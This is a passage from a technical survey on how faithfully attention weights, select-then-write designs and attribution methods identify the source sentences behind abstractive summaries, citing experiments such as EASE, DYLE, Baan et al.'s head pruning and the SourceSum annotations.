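F1 can be lower than both precision and recall because Kim and colleagues calculated it for each sentence and then averaged. Even with the best rule, the extractor missed about four in ten evidence sentences, and about four in ten of its choices were wrong. With generated summaries, its F1 score over whole summaries fell from 51.6 to 20.5 at best. Much of that fall may be due to the scoring rather than to worse pointing, because the scoring compared the evidence for a generated summary with the evidence for a human one, and the two summaries may cover different parts of the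 meeting.

### Selecting before writing

Li, Einolghozati and colleagues (2021), in *EASE*, put the pointer in front of the writer. An extractor gives each source sentence a probability of being kept, and a version of BART writes the summary from the kept sentences alone. The two parts train together under a principle called the information bottleneck. With x for the document, z for the selected text and y for the summary, the aim is to minimise

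I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The first term grows as the selection retains more of the document. The second rewards a selection from which one can predict the summary, and β sets the balance between them. Since these quantities are hard to compute, Li and colleagues train on an approximation:

loss = −log q(y | z) + β · (the sum of KL(pⱼ ‖ π) over all source sentences j)

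Here q(y | z) is the probability the writer gives the human summary, pⱼ is the extractor's probability of keeping sentence j, and π is the share of the source to keep. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when pⱼ equals π and grows as they move apart. With π at 0.3, raising pⱼ to 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.79β, so keeping a sentence is worthwhile only if it makes the summary noticeably easier to predict. β now multiplies the penalty on size, so raising it has the opposite effect from before. During training, the extractor uses values very close to 0 or 1 instead of a hard choice, which would block the training signal. At test time, it keeps the highest-scoring share π of the source.

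The writer encodes the selected text from scratch instead of reusing the extractor's vectors, because those vectors also contain context from the dropped sentences.

Using half of the source sentences, EASE scored 43.98 on ROUGE-1 for CNN/DailyMail, while BART scored 44.16 using the whole article. The gap was larger on XSum, where EASE scored 41.82 and BART scored 45.14. It also grows as the explanation gets shorter. When EASE generated summaries from only the three top-ranked sentences, its CNN/DailyMail score fell to 41.37, which was still about half a point higher than with the first three sentences of the article.

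Annotators rated 200 CNN/DailyMail examples on a scale from 1 to 5. EASE's summaries were about as consistent with the article as BART's (4.86 against 4.89) but covered the key points less well (3.80 against 4.13). Annotators also rated whether selected source sentences were the most important in the article. The three top-ranked sentences scored 4.45, against 4.38 for the article's first three. Annotators did not judge whether the summary came from these sentences.

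EASE also selects one set of source sentences for the whole summary. For a 30-sentence article, a reader would get 15 highlighted sentences and no indication of which summary sentence each one belongs to.

Mao and colleagues' system, DYLE, does provide that link. It picks up to 25 snippets of a long document, each a sentence or, in a meeting, one speaker's turn. The writer encodes each snippet separately, so there is no context mixing between them. For every output word, it computes a weight for each snippet s, and also the probability of the word given that snippet alone:

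P(w) = the sum of weight(s) · P(w | s) over all selected snippets s

This resembles the copying formula, except that a snippet can contribute to any word, including a paraphrase. A snippet's share of the word's probability is weight(s) · P(w | s) / P(w). For example, DYLE might give two snippets a weight of 0.5 each when generating "six" in the ferry summary. If the word's probability is 0.8 given the snippet about repairs and 0.1 given the other, their shares are 89% and 11%, although the weights are equal.

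Mao and colleagues plotted the weights, not the shares. In the model's own summaries, runs of words had high weights on particular snippets. For a random summary of another document, the weights were spread evenly. The weights therefore respond to the match between summary and source, as a good measure of support would. The shares have a weakness too, because each snippet's prediction also depends on the summary so far. Once the model has written "out of service for six", it may predict "weeks" from almost any snippet.

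DYLE's extractor is trained partly on greedy ROUGE labels and partly with a loss that pushes its scores towards the average weight the generator gave each snippet. This loss is appealing because it doesn't depend on a human summary's wording in the way the greedy labels do. On government reports, removing it lowered ROUGE-1 by less than half a point, while removing the training on greedy labels lowered it by 3.4 points. On meetings, the two drops were almost equal, at 1.9 and 2.3 points.

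Slobodkin and colleagues choose the source text for each summary sentence before writing it. Their system selects spans, groups them into clusters and writes one sentence per cluster, and each cluster serves as the citation for its sentence. They tested a variant with a December 2023 version of Google's Gemini on summaries that each covered several news articles. The citations averaged 75 tokens per sentence, against 844 for a baseline that cited whole articles, and annotators took 22 seconds instead of 47 to check them. The shorter citations fully supported 79.9% of the sentences, against 89.3% for the baseline. Searching for evidence after writing the summary produced longer citations than the variant did (138 tokens), and they supported fewer sentences on an automatic measure (67.8%, against 72.8% for the variant).

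### Is a selection faithful by construction?

The argument for select-then-write models is that if the writer receives only the selected text, the summary cannot draw on any other part of the document. The selection is then exactly the text the writer had available, so there is no need to test this for each summary.

EASE satisfies the premise because it removes the unselected sentences and encodes the selected ones afresh. Slobodkin and colleagues' system doesn't, at least with Gemini, because its prompts also include the text around the selected spans. The prompts put the spans between markers and instruct the model to cover "all and only" the marked text, but the model can still use the rest. The variant that annotators judged ties the summary to the spans even more loosely, since it handles all the spans in one pass and rewrites its draft sentences into a final summary.

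The results suggest that the summaries did draw on text outside the highlighted spans. Of 109 sentences that annotators judged unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as a highlighted span or in a neighbouring sentence. Later models may follow an instruction to use only the highlights more closely, but the instruction still wouldn't prevent them from using other text. For the version with a smaller, fine-tuned model, the paper describes the writing model's input as highlighted documents in the main text but as only the highlights in an appendix.

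Where the premise does hold, it justifies only the claim that the rest of the document did not reach the writer. The writer may not use much of what it receives, and it may add facts from its training, like "Scotland's capital" in the book festival story. A selection that covers half an article also doesn't narrow down the sources much. DYLE's selections from meetings were so broad that only about 4% of their words matched the human summary. Developers can make selections narrower, which reduced quality in EASE, or add finer links, such as DYLE's weights.

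A more serious objection is that the selector reads the whole document, so its choice can carry information that the chosen sentences don't contain. For example, if a court report states the verdict only in sentence 12, the selector might learn during joint training to pick a sentence about the jury's long deliberations when the verdict is guilty, and one about the crowded courtroom when it isn't. The writer could learn to produce "guilty" or "cleared" from that choice without ever receiving sentence 12, and the explanation would highlight a sentence that doesn't give the verdict. There are 4,060 ways to choose three sentences from thirty, enough to encode the answers to almost twelve yes-or-no questions.

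A code hidden in the choice of sentences is a bigger threat in models that sort documents into a few classes, where one hidden bit can settle the whole output. A summary contains names, figures and phrases that a choice of sentences could hardly encode. Such a code can develop only if the selector and writer adapt to each other, as they do in EASE. DYLE passes only the writer's average weights back to the extractor. Parts that train separately cannot develop a code, but their training depends on alignment labels, so it replaces the risk of hidden signals with the biases of those labels.

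One practical check is whether the selected sentences alone support the summary. In the court report, the word "guilty" would fail this check, whether it came from a hidden signal or a guess. Li and colleagues' annotators compared summaries with the full article, so they would have found the verdict in sentence 12 and noticed nothing wrong. Slobodkin and colleagues' annotators compared each sentence with its citation, which is the right comparison for this purpose.

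EASE also doesn't explain why it selects particular sentences. It could show that its writer received the ferry story's sentence about foot passengers and not the one about drivers, but it couldn't show why, because the extractor is itself a neural network that reads the whole document. Deleting an unselected sentence might change the scores of the others, or reduce the number of sentences that make up half the article, and so alter the summary. Judged by ablation, that sentence would then have influenced the summary even though the writer never saw it. Someone checking a claim in the summary can mostly ignore this, since they need the text that the claim rests on, but the highlights don't explain why the summary never mentions drivers.

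## Experiments on attention heads inside the model

Most summarisers have neither a copying term nor a selector that runs before the summary is written, but a developer can still easily read their cross-attention weights. In 2019, researchers began to argue over whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. They argued mainly about text classifiers, which assign a document one label, such as "positive" for a film review.

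### The dispute over classifiers

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two conditions they thought attention weights should meet if they explain a prediction. The first was that the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. But they often had little correlation with gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly, or with the effect of leaving words out, although those two measures agreed well with each other. The second was that a very different set of weights should not give the same prediction. But Jain and Wallace could shuffle the weights, or search for a set as different as possible, and get nearly the same prediction.

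For example, suppose context mixing has spread the positive tone of a review to the vectors at every position. Any weights that sum to one then produce a positive average, so the weights could fall on "brilliant" or on "by" without affecting the result.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had overwritten a trained model's attention weights separately for each document, and had not shown that any model would compute the replacement weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

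To make the test fairer, they trained a new model to imitate the original one's predictions while using different attention. Its training loss was

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

TVD, the total variation distance, measures how far the new model's predictions ŷₐ are from the original's ŷ_b. KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets the reward for moving them apart. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.41, out of a maximum of about 0.69. So even a properly trained model can have very different weights, though these were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found.

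Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave frozen attention weights to a simpler network that reads each word without its context. On the film reviews, this network had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an imitating model. The original weights evidently pick out informative words, but the test measures how useful the weights are to a different model, so it doesn't show that the original classifier relied on those words.

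Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They ignored the encoder and tested only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their effect on the output. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and ran the final layer again. In one type of model, the last attention layer assigns weights to whole sentences. For 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removing the sentence with the highest weight nor removing a random one changed this model's decision. This is probably partly because documents repeat information. For example, a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

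Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another until the model's decision changed. Removing items in order of attention weight usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ordering them by gradient often took fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the documents. They concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of an item's importance.

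### Why summarisers may differ

A classifier makes one decision about a whole document, whereas a summariser makes a new decision for every word. The decoder therefore needs different information at different steps, such as when it writes "six" and then "weeks" in the ferry summary. If every weight in a head were equal, the head would give the decoder the same vector c at each step and could not help it move from one fact to the next. Some classifiers lose almost nothing when their weights are made equal. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", found that fixing all the weights at equal values lowered the F1 score for sorting news into world and business stories only from 0.964 to 0.960.

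Their reading of Jain and Wallace's results also suggests that the type of output matters. Shuffling the attention weights changed the output much more when a model answered questions about CNN articles, the most open-ended of the tasks. Baan and colleagues also summarise a comparison of tasks by Vashishth and colleagues (2019), who concluded that attention can serve as an explanation where it plays a major role, as in translation, but not in text classification. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) likewise cites later work in which whether attention counts as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

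Classifiers that compare two texts are an intermediate case. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2021) examined a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The model's attention weights only loosely matched the words that annotators had highlighted, while a simple score for similarity in meaning matched them reasonably well. This comparison measures plausibility, so it doesn't show which words the classifier used.

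Summarisers are also harder to explain because a Transformer has dozens of attention heads, which give it many more ways to reach the same output than the classifiers that Wiegreffe and Pinter tested, which had one attention layer with one set of weights. Baan and colleagues proposed adapting Jain and Wallace's search to summarisers. A summariser usually keeps several candidate summaries, say five, while it writes. If altered attention left the five highest word probabilities nearly unchanged at every step, the summariser should produce the same summary. They also suggested taking a head that concentrates on places and redirecting it to people, to see whether people replace places in the summary. They left both experiments to future work and instead examined where the heads of a working summariser put their weight.

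### What the heads of a summariser attend to

In their two 2019 papers, Baan and colleagues analysed the 32 self-attention heads in their CopyTransformer's encoder, which mix context, and the 32 cross-attention heads in its decoder. They also compared two training runs that differed only in their random starting values. The two models had nearly equal ROUGE-1 scores on CNN/DailyMail, 38.76 and 38.81.

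They began by colouring the words of articles according to their weights. Some decoder heads appeared to pick out places, organisations, people or days of the week. But a head that seemed to focus on names failed to do so in an article about a craze for butter cookies in Hong Kong. To avoid relying on well-chosen examples, they measured three patterns over 1,000 articles:

| Pattern | Measure | Result |
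|---|---|---|
| Word class | How far the head's distribution of weight over nouns, verbs and so on departs from their frequency in the article (KL divergence) | Peaks at nouns and punctuation, but all divergences below 0.5 |
| Named entities | Share of the head's weight on names | About 0.3 for the most specialised heads, against 0.1 of the words in an article |
| Position | How often the largest weight falls on the current word or a neighbour | At least 0.8 for six encoder heads and 0.7 for at least five decoder heads |

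Even a head with three times the expected weight on names puts about 70% of its weight elsewhere. The position heads were much more consistent. In the decoder, several of them attended to the place in the article where the word being written, or the one before it, occurs. Such a head could help label copied text, but paraphrased text has no matching word in the article for it to attend to.

One decoder head in the first model concentrated on locations. The second model had no such head, though it had two that concentrated strongly on verbs. A developer who used the location head to label source sentences would therefore lose this source of labels by retraining the same model on the same data. Nobody can assume, without checking, that a head means the same thing in another model. The location head's weights are not thereby false for the first model, because the two models may work differently,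 and faithful explanations of them should then differ too.

### Removing heads

Baan and colleagues next switched off one head at a time and generated 1,000 summaries without it. ROUGE-1 changed significantly only when they switched off the copy head, not when they switched off the location head or any other.

They also let the model learn which heads to do without, using a method from translation research. Each head got a gate with a value between 0 and 1, and training minimised

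loss = (average of −log P(correct word)) + λ · (approximate number of open gates)

With λ at 3, training closed 34 of the 64 gates, 20 in the encoder and 14 in the decoder. ROUGE-1 fell only from 38.76 to 38.67. Training removed the location head but kept all the position heads, which made up almost half of the remaining heads.

These results seem to count against attention labels, and Baan and colleagues concluded that one should be very careful about using attention for transparency in summarisation. However, ROUGE is a crude measure of a head's influence, because a model could replace one good sentence with another and keep its score. The two training runs had overall scores only 0.05 points apart, but their scores on individual articles differed by eight points on average. Removing a head might likewise have changed many summaries without making them better or worse overall.

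Removing a head can also have no effect because another head does the same thing. Suppose two heads each add 3 points to the score of the word "six", and the closest rival, "several", has 2 points. If either head is switched off, "six" still wins by 3 to 2, so the summary changes only if both are removed. Testing one head at a time would make each look unimportant, although the model used both.

Something like this may have happened in the pruned model. After the removal of the 34 heads, switching off any one of six remaining heads significantly lowered the score, and most of the six were strong position heads. The comparison isn't perfect, because the rest of the model could adapt while the gates were closing. For the same reason, the pruned model's good score cannot show that the original model made no use of those 34 heads.

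Redundancy undermines the practice of presenting one readable head's weights as the explanation. If other heads can produce the same word without that head, its weights show at best part of how the model produced the word. Redundancy also does not show that the location head mattered. Testing that would require removing groups of heads together, or measuring the probability of the original words instead of ROUGE.

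### Forcing attention to be selective

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so some weight always falls on irrelevant words. Baan and colleagues replaced it with sparsemax, which can. For a list of scores z, sparsemax chooses the weights p that lie closest to z, among all lists of non-negative weights that sum to one:

sparsemax(z) = the p that minimises ‖p − z‖²

With scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. Sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

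Using sparsemax throughout the encoder set 97% of its attention weights to zero, with almost no loss in ROUGE-1 (38.73). Using it in the copy head roughly halved the score. Baan and colleagues therefore left the decoder's top layer unchanged and used sparsemax everywhere else, which gave a score of 38.51. The heads then focused more sharply on particular word classes and names, and nine of them made a significant difference when switched off.

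Baan and colleagues could prune 43 of this model's 64 heads, more than before, with ROUGE-1 still at 38.45, even though sparsity had seemed to make the heads both easier to interpret and more important. Pruning removed most of the heads that had specialised in names or word classes. One surviving encoder head attended almost exclusively to the word "the". A head with a clean attention map therefore may not do anything a reader would recognise as choosing content.

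### Comparing attention with the effect of removing input

None of these experiments measured whether the parts of the input with the highest attention weights were the ones that influenced the output. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) measured this in encoder–decoders that transcribe or translate speech. In these models, the decoder uses the encoder's vectors through cross-attention, as it does in encoder–decoders that summarise text.

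For each output word, they estimated how much each part of the audio mattered, which they called its saliency. They blanked out random parts of the recording, 20,000 times in all, and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed each time. The parts whose removal changed the probabilities most got the highest saliency. They then repeated the procedure, blanking out the encoder's output vectors instead of the audio.

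Comparing attention with both sets of scores separates two possible reasons for a mismatch. Blanking out audio affects everything that follows, including the context mixing in the encoder. Attention weights cannot reflect that mixing because they apply only to the encoder's output vectors. Blanking out those vectors instead bypasses the encoder, so if context mixing were the only problem, attention should match the second set of scores almost perfectly.

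The match did improve, but it stayed far from perfect. These are correlations for attention averaged over all heads and layers, where 1 would be complete agreement:

| Task | Model size (parameters) | With audio saliency | With encoder-output saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English transcription | 125 million | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| English transcription | 878 million | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Italian transcription | 878 million | 0.54 | 0.57 |
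| English to Italian | 878 million | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Italian to English | 474 million | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Papi and colleagues conclude that attention accounts for about 50% of the relevance of the input and, at best, 52–75% of the relevance measured at the encoder output. These percentages are correlations treated as shares. Statisticians usually square a correlation to get the share of variation it explains, so a correlation of 0.5 would explain 25% and one of 0.75 about 56%. The phrase "half explanation" is best read as describing moderate agreement.

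The size of the context-mixing effect is also uncertain. Audio saliency covers both time and pitch, so the researchers had to reduce it to time alone before comparing it with attention. In a preliminary test, taking the highest value instead of the average raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.57, an increase about as large as some of the gains in the table. They used the highest value in the main experiments because it gave better explanations. This step is less likely to explain the mismatch that remains at the encoder output, since those scores didn't need to be reduced.

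As a check that did not rely on correlation, they deleted the highest-ranked audio step by step and tracked errors in the transcript. If a ranking is better, deleting audio in that order should cause errors sooner. Attention scored 41.2 on this test, worse than both saliency reduced to the same resolution (52.9) and the full saliency maps (91.3).

In the smallest model, single heads' correlations with audio saliency ranged from −0.02 to 0.52, and the first two layers were close to useless. Averaging the heads of the last layer gave a correlation of 0.59, higher than any single head's. This supports combining heads when making relevance labels, as long as the weak early layers don't outweigh the later ones.

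Transcription should suit attention well, since every output word has a definite place in the recording and the words come in order. A summary sentence may condense several passages from different parts of a document, so raw attention is unlikely to be more faithful in summarisation than in transcription. However, audio and text differ enough that the speech figures cannot replace a measurement on summarisers.

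*Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova's 2020 question of why researchers worry about attention when saliency methods exist. Papi and colleagues' computing times suggest that one reason is speed. With the smallest model, producing the transcripts and extracting the attention took about two and a half minutes, whereas producing the audio saliency maps took about 27 hours.

### Correcting the weights

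Because a head multiplies each weight aᵢ by a value vector, a large weight on a tiny vector contributes very little. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed measuring the size of the product:

contribution(i) = ‖aᵢ · vᵢ‖ = aᵢ · ‖vᵢ‖

Here vᵢ is the value vector after the head's output transformation, which lets it be combined with the output of the other heads, and ‖vᵢ‖ is its length. For example, a head might put 0.7 of its weight on a full stop whose vector has length 0.1, and 0.3 on "cracks", whose vector has length 2. The contributions are then 0.07 and 0.6, so "cracks" contributes more despite its lower weight.

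The correction deals with cases where attention collects on a position that contributes little information. It can't show what the model does with the information afterwards. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example from language models instructed not to use a particular word. When the model had a strong tendency to produce the forbidden word, the word's mention in the instruction got nearly the same average attention weight whether the model used the word anyway (0.011) or obeyed (0.012).

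Value zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the weights with a small experiment inside the model. As Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, describe it, one sets the value vector at position j to zero, leaves all queries and keys alone, and recomputes the vector at position i. The score is

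C(i, j) = 1 − cos(xᵢ without j, xᵢ)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the score is zero if removing j does not change the direction of xᵢ. If the cosine falls to 0.9, the score is 0.1. Unlike Serrano and Smith's removals, this one does not increase the other weights to make up for the one removed. The score misses changes that only make xᵢ longer or shorter. It also measures only the effect on one layer's vector, which later layers may amplify or not use.

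Neither formula traces information from the finished vectors of the encoder back to the source words. ALTI+, which Ferrando and colleagues (2022) developed for translation models, does this in two stages. In the first, it splits each new vector y in a layer into parts t₁, t₂ and so on, one for every position that fed into it, and scores each part by how much of y would be missing without it:

cⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − tⱼ‖), divided by the total for all parts

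In this formula, ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values in y. For example, let y = (4, 0) be the sum of t₁ = (5, 1) and t₂ = (−1, −1). Removing t₁ leaves a remainder of size 2, so t₁ scores 4 − 2 = 2. Removing t₂ leaves a remainder of size 6, which is larger than y's size of 4, so t₂ scores 0. Scoring by length alone would have given t₂ some credit even though it points away from y.

In the second stage, ALTI+ multiplies these shares through the layers. Let E hold the share of each source word in each finished encoder vector. For decoder layer l, let Aₗ hold the shares that come from the encoder's vectors, and Bₗ the shares that come from the decoder's own vectors in the layer below. The share of each source word in the decoder's vectors is then

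Sₗ = Aₗ · E + Bₗ · Sₗ₋₁

with S₀ = 0, because the decoder starts out with nothing but the summary so far. Take a single decoder layer that is about to write "boat" in the ferry summary. Suppose it draws 0.4 from the encoder's vector for "boat" and 0.6 from the summary so far. If context mixing has made that encoder vector 70% source sentence 4 and 30% source sentence 1, the two sentences get shares of 0.28 and 0.12. Plain cross-attention would have given sentence 4 the entire weight.

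The source shares in this example add up to 0.4, not to one. ALTI+ can therefore show that a word depends little on the document, which softmax weights can't do. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report that Dale and colleagues (2023) used scores based on ALTI+ to detect hallucinated translations. However, the multiplication assumes that the information in a vector is uniformly blended. A layer that draws on the vector for "boat" is counted as taking 30% of its information from sentence 1, even if it uses only the part that came from sentence 4. The calculation also ends at the decoder's last vector, so it doesn't explain why that vector led to "boat" and not "ferry".

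### Teaching a second model with attention maps

Nourbakhsh and colleagues used a less direct test to compare eight attribution methods. They used each method to map which source words mattered to a trained translation model, the teacher, for each word of the translation. They then trained a new model, the student, which received the maps as well as the source text. They reasoned that the better a map captures how the teacher connects source and translation, the more it should help the student.

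The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation, for German to English. Here the student multiplied its own attention scores by the map. The two teachers are Marian-MT and mBART.

| Map given to the student | Marian-MT | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 26.1 |
| Plain gradients | 33.8 | 28.4 |
| Cross-attention | 45.8 | 39.0 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 |

For Marian-MT, cross-attention averaged over all heads and layers was as good as value zeroing and much better than plain gradients. It did much worse for mBART, whose attention puts high weights on the last source token for every word of the translation. When the student added the map to its scores instead of multiplying them by it, mBART's attention lowered BLEU slightly, to 25.0, while value zeroing raised it to 43.4. Whether raw attention needs correcting therefore depends on the model, and a developer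 can check for mBART's problem by looking for one source position that gets high weight whatever the output.

The methods ranked similarly when the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translations instead of human ones. With Marian-MT, cross-attention raised BLEU from 54.6 to 75.4, and plain gradients raised it to 66.6. Serrano and Smith seem to contradict this, since they found that gradients often ranked inputs better than attention did, but they measured how quickly removing inputs changed a classifier's decision, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured how much a map helped another model translate.

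That help may have little to do with faithfulness. The researchers computed each map from the finished translation and gave it to the student even during testing, so the map could reveal something about the answer, such as the order of its words. Random maps lowered the scores, so not just any map helps, but some maps may still reveal more of the answer than others. The maps helped when the student used them in its encoder but mostly did harm in its cross-attention, perhaps because they no longer fitted once the student chose a word that differed from the translation used to compute them.

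The researchers also trained a separate Transformer to predict the maps from the source and its translation alone. The more accurately it predicted the three highest-ranked source words, the more the maps had helped the student, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 across the eight methods. However, a map of which source words correspond to which translated words would be predictable from the two texts whether or not the teacher had used those source words. This test therefore cannot distinguish source words that influenced the teacher from source words that support its translation.

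## Checking labels against sentences chosen by annotators

A person who reads an article and its summary can usually say which sentences the summary draws on. Suhara and Alikaniotis collected such judgements in a test set called SourceSum and compared them with several kinds of relevance label, including cross-attention. The articles come from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. People wrote some of the summaries, and two PEGASUS models, one trained on each dataset, generated the rest.

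### What the annotators decided

Expert annotators read 2,000 document-summary pairs, taking CNN/DailyMail summaries one sentence at a time. They marked each document sentence as contributing if it "would be valuable in writing the summary" and as non-contributing if it was not needed for it. They then judged whether someone could write the summary from the contributing sentences alone.

Suhara and Alikaniotis dropped the pairs that failed the second question, which left 238 from XSum and 973 from CNN/DailyMail, or 1,211 in total. Most of the dropped pairs were from XSum, where annotators judged only 37% of PEGASUS's summaries fully reconstructable, compared with 95% for CNN/DailyMail. Because of this filtering, the final set cannot be used to test how a labelling method behaves on unsupported summaries, the cases where a reader most needs to know that something is wrong.

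In a pilot, the annotators chose among three labels (essential, related and unrelated) and agreed poorly. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.443. It rose to 0.8 after the researchers switched to two labels, clarified the definitions and excluded documents of more than 15 sentences. Part of the improvement presumably came from making the task easier, and the results may not hold for long documents.

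The two definitions also leave a gap. If the ferry story gave the length of the repairs twice, each sentence would be valuable in writing "six weeks", but someone could write the summary with only one of them.

### Scoring and ranking the sentences

Suhara and Alikaniotis score each source sentence *s* by its average cross-attention weight, taken over all heads and layers, all words in the sentence and all words in the summary *Y*. They compare this with a method of their own, perplexity gain, which deletes a source sentence and measures how much worse the model then predicts the same summary. With |Y| for the number of words in the summary, perplexity is

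PPL(Y | X) = exp(−(1 / |Y|) × the sum of log P(y) over all words y in Y)

and the score of a sentence is

gain(s) = PPL(Y | X without s) − PPL(Y | X)

For example, if the model gives every word of a summary a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If deleting source sentence 3 lowers each probability to 0.4, the perplexity rises to 2.5 and the gain is 0.5. If deleting a sentence makes no difference, the gain is zero. Perplexity gain therefore measures influence, like other scores based on removing text.

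Both methods rank the sentences of a document, and mean average precision (MAP) measures how near the top the marked sentences come. For this measure, a sentence counted as marked if two annotators had chosen it. At the rank of each marked sentence, MAP takes the fraction of the sentences so far that are marked. It averages these fractions for each summary, then averages the results over all summaries. If annotators marked sentences 1 and 3 of the ferry story, and a method ranks them first and third, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average for that summary is 0.83.

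The other measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), accounts for the number of votes. In its simplest form, it divides the votes for the sentence at rank r by log₂(r + 1), adds up the results, and divides by the total for the best possible order. If sentence 1 had three votes and sentence 3 had two, the ranking above would score (3 + 2/2) / (3 + 2/1.585) = 0.94.

### Attention comes last

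These are the MAP scores for summaries that PEGASUS wrote:

| Method | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity gain | 0.775 | 0.814 |
| SimCSE (similarity of sentence embeddings) | 0.702 | 0.847 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word embeddings) | 0.688 | 0.854 |
| ROUGE (shared words) | 0.674 | 0.848 |
| GPT-3.5, asked to score each sentence | 0.541 | 0.504 |
| LexRank | 0.530 | 0.423 |
| Cross-attention | 0.476 | 0.354 |
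| Random order (rough estimate) | 0.45 | 0.32 |

LexRank favours sentences that resemble many others in the document. It doesn't use the summary, yet it beat cross-attention on both datasets. Cross-attention also came last on NDCG. The figures for a random order are estimates based on the average document, which has 10.3 sentences in XSum, 3.1 of them marked by annotators, and 11.6 in CNN/DailyMail, 1.7 of them marked. By these estimates, averaged cross-attention was hardly better than chance.

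Attention failed to find most of the sentences annotators marked on CNN/DailyMail, and paraphrase can't be the main reason. PEGASUS copied heavily there, with only 3% of its summary words absent from the article, and simple word overlap found most of the marked sentences.

In one XSum example, the PEGASUS summary said that the Nigg Energy Park in Ross-shire had won a contract to assemble offshore wind turbines. Annotators marked sentences 1 and 8, which mention work on a wind farm and a contract involving the park. Perplexity gain ranked these two sentences highest. Cross-attention ranked the last of the article's 14 sentences first, which is about the benefits of future wind farms, and a regional director's comments second. The annotators' choice is also open to question, because only sentences 2 and 3 say anything about assembling turbines and neither is marked.

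Perplexity gain did best on XSum, and Suhara and Alikaniotis conclude from this that finding the sources of abstractive summaries requires access to the summariser. But it did almost as well (0.771) on the XSum summaries that people, not PEGASUS, had written, so its agreement with annotators doesn't show that it traced how PEGASUS wrote its own summaries. A model trained on BBC articles may simply be good at identifying which sentences make a given summary predictable.

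### Unmarked sentences still matter to the model

According to the annotators, someone could write each summary from the marked sentences alone. To test whether models could do this, Suhara and Alikaniotis deleted all the other sentences and had the models generate new summaries. On XSum, PEGASUS's ROUGE-1 score fell from 53.40 to 48.36, and BART's fell from 50.32 to 47.29. Given only the marked sentences of an article about a council election, PEGASUS invented a quotation and got the Conservative leader's name wrong. With the full article, it correctly reported that the Conservatives had taken control.

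The unmarked sentences evidently influenced the XSum summaries, even though the annotators didn't need them. On CNN/DailyMail, the deletions removed an even larger share of each article, yet scores rose slightly for PEGASUS (from 47.13 to 47.55) and by about two points for BART. This makes it less likely that the XSum result arose only because the deletions left short, disjointed articles unlike those the models had trained on. Suhara and Alikaniotis suggest that in abstractive summarisation the unmarked sentences supply context that makes the model more confident.

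Comparing the methods' scores also shows that influence and the annotators' choices differ. Suhara and Alikaniotis found that on CNN/DailyMail, cross-attention agreed least with the annotators, but no other method correlated more strongly with perplexity gain, a measure of influence. Its correlation was 0.17, while ROUGE and BERTScore, which agreed most with the annotators, reached only 0.12. Still, 0.17 is low, and cross-attention's correlation on XSum was only 0.05, which counts against averaged attention as a guide to influence.

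### Better results on medical summaries

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cite-While-You-Generate*, got much better results from attention in decoder-only models. They tested it on two kinds of summary: the "impression" that concludes a chest X-ray report, generated from the report's findings, and summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. An early version of the method works as follows:

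1. For each word the model writes, average its attention over all layers and heads.
2. Take the three source words with the highest weights, and assign the new word to the source sentence that contains most of them.
3. Cite a source sentence if at least 16% of the words in the summary sentence were assigned to it.

For a 20-word summary sentence, step 3 requires at least four words. On 256 text-only cases with the model Qwen2.5-VL, attention-based citations had an F1 score of 76.3, and 58.7% of them matched the reference set exactly. Similarity between sentence embeddings had an F1 score of 72.1 and 41.7% exact matches, while asking the model to name its own sources had an F1 score of 40.1 and 27.8% exact matches. With a second model, LLaVA-NeXT, attention was slightly behind embeddings on F1 (62.3 against 63.9) but ahead on exact matches (23.3% against 13.5%). The researchers chose the three-word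 and 16% thresholds by testing different values on the same cases, which probably inflates attention's scores, although they also tuned the embedding method.

A later version, ClinTrace, instead sums the averaged weights over the words of each source sentence. With Qwen3-8B, F1 rose to 92 on radiology reports and 88 on dialogues, while embedding similarity scored close to chance.

These scores use a different kind of reference label. For the dialogues, another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the numbered source passages and one summary sentence, and listed the passages from which the sentence drew "content or meaning". It was given no information about how the summariser had produced the sentence, so the labels record apparent support, as the SourceSum annotations do.

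### Why the two studies disagree

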